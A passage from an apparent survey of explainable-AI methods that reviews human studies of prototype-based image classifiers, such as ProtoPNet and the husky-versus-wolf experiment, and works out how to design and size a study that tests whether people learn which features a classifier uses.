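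The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed value. For example, a bank might approve anyone with an income above 30,000, including an applicant who earns 40,000. If the tester replaces her income with the average of 35,000, the bank still approves her and income seems not to matter. But income seems decisive if the tester replaces it with zero, because the bank then refuses her. A tester who covers up part of a photograph also has to choose what to put in its place.

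A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the explainer also reports which test produced it and what replaced the missing features. She should use the keeping test to find out whether a shared feature explains why two birds got the same label, and the removal test to find out what would have changed the label.

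## Testing whether prototypes help people understand a classifier

An explanation can list exactly which features a classifier used and still mislead its reader. Researchers have to test people to find out whether this happens, and the results depend heavily on the questions they ask.

### What a study can measure

Suppose a classifier uses only the background to identify waterbirds. A viewer sees the mallard on the lake as the prototype of "waterbird" and concludes that the classifier recognises ducks by their shape. Researchers could test her understanding in five ways, and she might do well on the first four.

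Researchers could ask a participant whether she likes the explanation, and she may well say yes. They could ask whether she trusts the classifier, and she has some reason to, since it labels every photograph in the collection correctly. If they asked her to predict its labels, she would usually be right even if she thought it relied on the bird rather than the background, because ducks are mostly on water and sparrows on land. She could also catch its errors without knowing their cause. If the classifier labels a sparrow beside a pond "waterbird", she can see that the bird is a sparrow and reject the label. Researchers would discover her mistake only by asking which feature the classifier relied on.

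A prediction test can also reveal the mistake, but only if it uses photographs that separate the two features, such as the duck on the lawn. A test with ordinary photographs mostly measures whether people know what the class contains.

Karolczak and Stefanowski complain that researchers rarely evaluate explanations with people, and that those who do often rely on user satisfaction. A user can be satisfied with an explanation and still have a completely wrong idea of the classifier.

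### Naming the feature

In the clearest test of this kind, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten photographs with the classifier's labels to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but it had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw which regions of each photograph a feature attribution method had picked out as important, and answered the same questions again.

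| | After the labelled photographs | After the important regions |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

This is good evidence that showing people the parts a classifier used helps them more than examples alone. The comparison probably favored the examples, because two of the ten photographs broke the usual pairing of wolves with snow, whereas a typical wolf for this classifier would just be a wolf on snow. Even so, more than half of the students missed the snow, and those who noticed it also suggested other patterns.

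An obvious weakness of the study is that the same students answered twice. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help, and there was no control group that took a second look without the highlighted regions. This seems unlikely to account for all 13 of the extra students. Snow is also easy to recognise once someone points to it. Highlighting would not have worked as well for the compression traces that misled the bird networks described earlier, because viewers can't see them.

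### Predicting the label

Four teams have tested people on explanations from ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network that compares patches of a photograph with ten prototypes per class. Participants' scores range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing because the tasks differed.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes of a class and asked them to pick the class from a list of ten. The classes were everyday ones, so the task didn't require expert knowledge of birds.

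In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw a photograph with its ten best-matching prototypes and guessed which label the network had chosen. Each prototype came with its class number and a percentage for how strongly it matched.

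*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also used Mechanical Turk, with 50 people for each of 19 studies. In the main task, participants saw a bird photograph with four possible labels and an explanation for each, and chose the label they thought was correct. For ProtoPNet, the explanations showed which prototypes matched which parts of the photograph, but not the similarity scores. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

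In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed participants the two species the network rated most probable, with the strongest prototypes for each but no probabilities. Participants had to say which species the network had predicted.

| Study | What people had to identify | Correct with ProtoPNet | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | The class that the prototypes belong to | 98% | 10% |
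| Davoodi and colleagues | The network's label, given class numbers and match percentages | 96.0% | Depends on the classes shown |
| Kim and colleagues | The correct label out of four | 54.5% | 25% |
| Ma and colleagues | The network's label out of two | 51.5% | 50% |

The 98% shows that people can recognise a class from its prototypes, but not that they know how the network recognises it. The same participants found only 27% of the prototypes fully useful for identifying the class. With ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, they identified the class only 55% of the time. Many of ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to any one class.

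The test's design also made the 96.0% easier to reach. Participants could add up the percentages for each class number and choose the class with the highest total, without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues had also removed the photographs for which the ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's label. The result still shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum. That can't be taken for granted, since the score was only 48.8% for ProtoPool, a related network in which several classes share a prototype. Keeping only ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes reproduced just 12% of its labels on bird photographs, so a short explanation of ProtoPool leaves out most of what determines the label.

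Kim et al. and Ma et al. both withheld the scores, and participants did far worse. They had to judge from the pictures alone how well each patch matched its prototype, and their judgements often differed from the network's scores.

### Whether the matches look like matches

Davoodi and colleagues tested this judgement separately. They showed participants a prototype beside the region it had matched in a new photograph, and asked whether the two were conceptually similar. Across six part-prototype networks, participants said yes in only 32% to 43% of cases, with ProtoPNet at 40%. The photographs showed birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs.

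Some of these failures may come from the display. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active part of each heatmap, and the heatmaps of these networks often mark the wrong place, as the tests of ProtoTree described earlier show. But they also noticed that one network, TesNet, reached about 88% accuracy on seven kinds of animal with a single prototype for each, although the prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. A better display would not fix this, because the network classifies a photograph correctly whenever the photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, whether or not the two look alike.

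Kim and colleagues compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, close to zero. They also report a gap between ratings and scores for ProtoPNet, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where a negative value means agreement, and neither was statistically significant. The reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only about ten points, which could easily miss a fairly strong relationship.

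Davoodi and colleagues also asked people whether each prototype was good, meaning that it marked only identifying parts of the subject. People accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes, 90% of ProtoTree's and 66% of ProtoPNet's. This is a reasonable way to find out whether prototypes are easy to recognise, but it would be a bad way to choose between explanations, because participants would have rejected a prototype of plain water even if the network recognised ducks by the water.

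One remedy for unclear matches is to show more pictures. Ma and colleagues modified ProtoPNet so that each prototype is a small region of the embedding space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the region illustrates the same prototype, so a viewer can look for what the patches have in common. In their example, ProtoPNet matches a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a single patch with a red throat, and a viewer would naturally think that the match depended on the red. The modified network shows several patches, some with grey throats. The prototype seems to represent the grey head and the way it meets the pale breast.

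People who saw several patches per prototype identified the network's label 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who saw one. The difference was statistically significant ($p=0.003$), and the reported statistics are consistent with about 49 people in each group. Borowski and colleagues similarly found that people predicted a network's activations better from several reference images than from one. But every participant answered questions about the same ten photographs, and the result might differ with others. Nobody asked participants what the patches had in common, so it is only a guess that they did better because they had identified the right property.

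### Catching errors and trusting too much

In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants one label at a time with its explanation and asked how confident they were that the label was correct. Besides the two prototype networks, they tested two methods that produce heatmaps. GradCAM highlights the regions of a photograph that contributed most to an ordinary network's label, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions. These are the results for bird photographs:

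| Explanation | Correct labels that people believed | Wrong labels that people believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a classifier even when it is wrong. Their data can't show that the explanations caused this trust, because no group saw labels without explanations. They left this group out because, with the species names hidden, it would have had nothing to base an answer on. That is a good reason when measuring accuracy, but a comparison for trust also needs the share of labels people believe by default. If people with no explanation also believe about 60% of wrong labels, then the explanations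 merely failed to reduce their trust in wrong labels.

The last column is more useful because it shows how well people separated right labels from wrong ones. ProtoPNet scores highest there, although GradCAM did better in the task with four labels. With GradCAM, people chose the correct label 71.2% of the time for photographs that the network had labelled correctly. When the network was wrong, they found the correct label only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, yet they could tell which label the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. They understood the heatmaps fairly well, but this did not help them see that the network was mistaken. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the task with the prototype networks.

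ProtoTree's results were poor because participants had trouble judging whether a given prototype was present in the photograph. The tree structure was not the cause, since participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

Which examples people see also affects how many errors they catch. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their 98 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Each participant judged 36 digits, half of which the network had labelled wrongly. Beside each digit were three training examples of the class the network had chosen. One group saw the nearest examples by a measure based on the network's internals. The other saw examples picked by a new method:

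1. For each class, it uses feature attributions to find the regions of the image that matter most to the network.
2. It computes the median image of the class, pixel by pixel.
3. It selects the three training examples that are closest to the median image in the important regions.

The formula, as Ford and Keane print it, does not include the new digit, so every digit assigned to a class would get the same three examples. Their experiment therefore in effect compares class prototypes with nearest neighbours.

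Participants who saw the prototypes judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, a difference of about two digits out of 36. They also took less time, 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. When rating how correct the labels were on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the wrong labels a lower rating than the other group (2.49 compared with 2.83) and the correct labels almost the same rating.

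This makes sense because when a network labels a badly written 6 as a 7, the nearest 7s in the training data tend to be badly written too, which makes the label look reasonable. A typical 7 makes the mistake obvious. Ford and Keane also cite earlier research in which examples near the boundary between two classes were often more informative than nearest neighbours. They did not test boundary examples, but comparing them with typical ones would be worthwhile.

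The experiment supports using prototypes to check labels. It does not show that participants understood the network, because they could do the whole task by comparing shapes. The attributions only helped to choose the examples, and participants did not see which regions had mattered to the classification.

The most recent experiment used a computer-controlled car in a racing game. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a way of choosing one prototype scene for each of the car's actions, such as accelerating or braking. Twenty-five people saw these prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the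 ordinary game but failed in the other ten, which had new kinds of road and red obstacles.

The groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. For the unfamiliar ones, Vamshi and Yang report that people with prototypes were more sensitive to the danger, while the others tended to overestimate safety. They plot the ratings but report no significance test, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The scenes were also a problem, because every familiar one was safe and every unfamiliar one was dangerous. A participant could give perfect ratings by noticing which scenes looked unusual, and pictures of ordinary driving would help with that even if they explained nothing about the car. Karolczak and Stefanowski claim this benefit for prototypes, that they warn people when an input is unlike the data, and the experiment modestly supports it. To find out whether people understood the car, the researchers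 would have to add unfamiliar scenes that it handles well and familiar ones where it fails.

### Liking an explanation

People like explanations and will accept a less accurate model to get them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. So these participants would have accepted a car that made considerably more mistakes in return for explanations that had barely helped them spot errors.

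Their ratings of their own understanding weren't very informative either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they had seen their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

Ford and Keane found the opposite mismatch. Their prototypes improved people's judgements but did not significantly change how helpful they found the explanations, how satisfied they were or how much they trusted the system. Ford and Keane point out that this may be good, because better judgement without extra trust lowers the risk that people rely on a system they do not understand. A satisfaction survey would not have detected the improvement.

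Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study in which people consistently preferred examples to feature attributions and also understood them better, for images, text and audio. Preference matters to product designers because people ignore explanations they dislike. But the answers Kim and colleagues got about the grocery checkout and the self-driving car show that preference is only loosely connected with performance, and a preference for examples does not establish whether people learn more about a classifier from examples or from feature attributions.

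### Feature attributions have failed too

Adding feature attributions does not always help. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe an experiment in which people who saw a clear list of feature weights were worse at detecting a faulty model than people who saw no explanation. In another, attributions did not improve the joint performance of people and an AI system, and they led people to accept wrong predictions. In the GradCAM results, people also believed two thirds of the wrong labels.

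The husky experiment set a different task, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. The students in that experiment had to say how a classifier worked, while people in the other experiments mostly had to decide whether a particular output was right. Knowing which features the classifier used is often not enough for that. A bank clerk may learn that the classifier refused an applicant because of her income and still not know whether she would have repaid the loan. The students also knew that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf. An attribution is most useful to people who can judge whether the classifier's reason is sensible, and participants who cannot tell two species of sparrow apart are unlikely to be able to judge this when the reason is a patch of wing.

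The paper that reported the husky experiment also describes one in which attributions helped people with no training in machine learning. Two classifiers sorted messages into "Christianity" and "atheism", and one had learned to use accidental clues, such as the names of authors. That classifier scored higher than the other on held-out messages from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone relying on the held-out scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. Participants saw at most six messages, with the six most important words in each, and most could tell which classifier would do better in the real world. They did better when a program chose the messages to cover as many important words as possible than when it picked them at random.

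The choice of examples and the marking of features both contributed to this result. The result concerned messages rather than class prototypes, but the same approach should also work with prototypes that differ in the features the classifier relied on.

### Designing a test that can tell

Most of these experiments would not reveal whether people had learned which features mattered. A better test uses two classifiers with the same prototypes and different reasons, like the shape classifier and the background classifier from earlier:

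1. Train one classifier on photographs in which ducks are always on water and sparrows on land, and the other on photographs in which researchers have pasted the birds onto random backgrounds.
2. Check that both give the same labels throughout the collection from which the prototypes will come, and that they disagree about ducks on land and sparrows on water.
3. Select the prototypes without using either classifier's internals, so that they are the same for both.
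4. Assign each participant at random to one of the classifiers and one type of explanation.
5. Ask which feature the classifier uses, the bird or the background, and then ask for its label for a duck on a lawn.

With the prototypes alone, participants can't do better than chance. Suppose a share $q$ of them answer "the bird". Since the pictures are the same for both classifiers, $q$ is the same too, apart from random variation. If half of the participants have each classifier, the expected share of correct answers is

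$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

Including both classifiers is essential. Most people probably assume that a bird classifier relies on the bird, so $q$ might be 0.8. If a study used only the shape classifier, 80% of people would then appear to have understood it from its prototypes, when they had only guessed correctly.

The interesting comparisons are between explanations that add information beyond the prototypes. One group could see the prototypes with a criticism, another could see them with the important features marked, and a third could see a duck on a lawn with its label. The masks of *Alike Parts*, whose benefit to users is still untested, could be compared in the same way on tabular data. Researchers should first check that each explanation is faithful, because participants who correctly read a wrong marking will give the wrong answer.

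The groups also have to be large enough. Suppose that 60% of people answer correctly with one explanation, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75% with another. For one answer per person, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.1875)}{0.15^2}\approx 149$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning the study would detect a difference of this size four times out of five. So each group needs about 150 people. With 25 per group, as in the racing experiment, a study with one answer per person would detect the same difference only about one time in five. Larger differences need fewer people, and detecting a rise from 50% to 75% takes about 55 per group.

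Asking each person several questions helps, but less than one might hope, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right as well. If the correlation between a person's answers is $\rho$, then $m$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 3.6, so about 42 people per group would be enough. This works for predicting labels. It does not work so well for naming the feature, because the first question already tells people what to look for. Researchers who want several answers to that question from each person need several pairs of classifiers, which would be a good idea anyway, since a result about birds and backgrounds may not hold for colour and texture.

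This testing is fairly cheap. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and one of their studies cost $70 for 50 people who spent about seven minutes each. At that rate, two groups of 150 would cost about $420.
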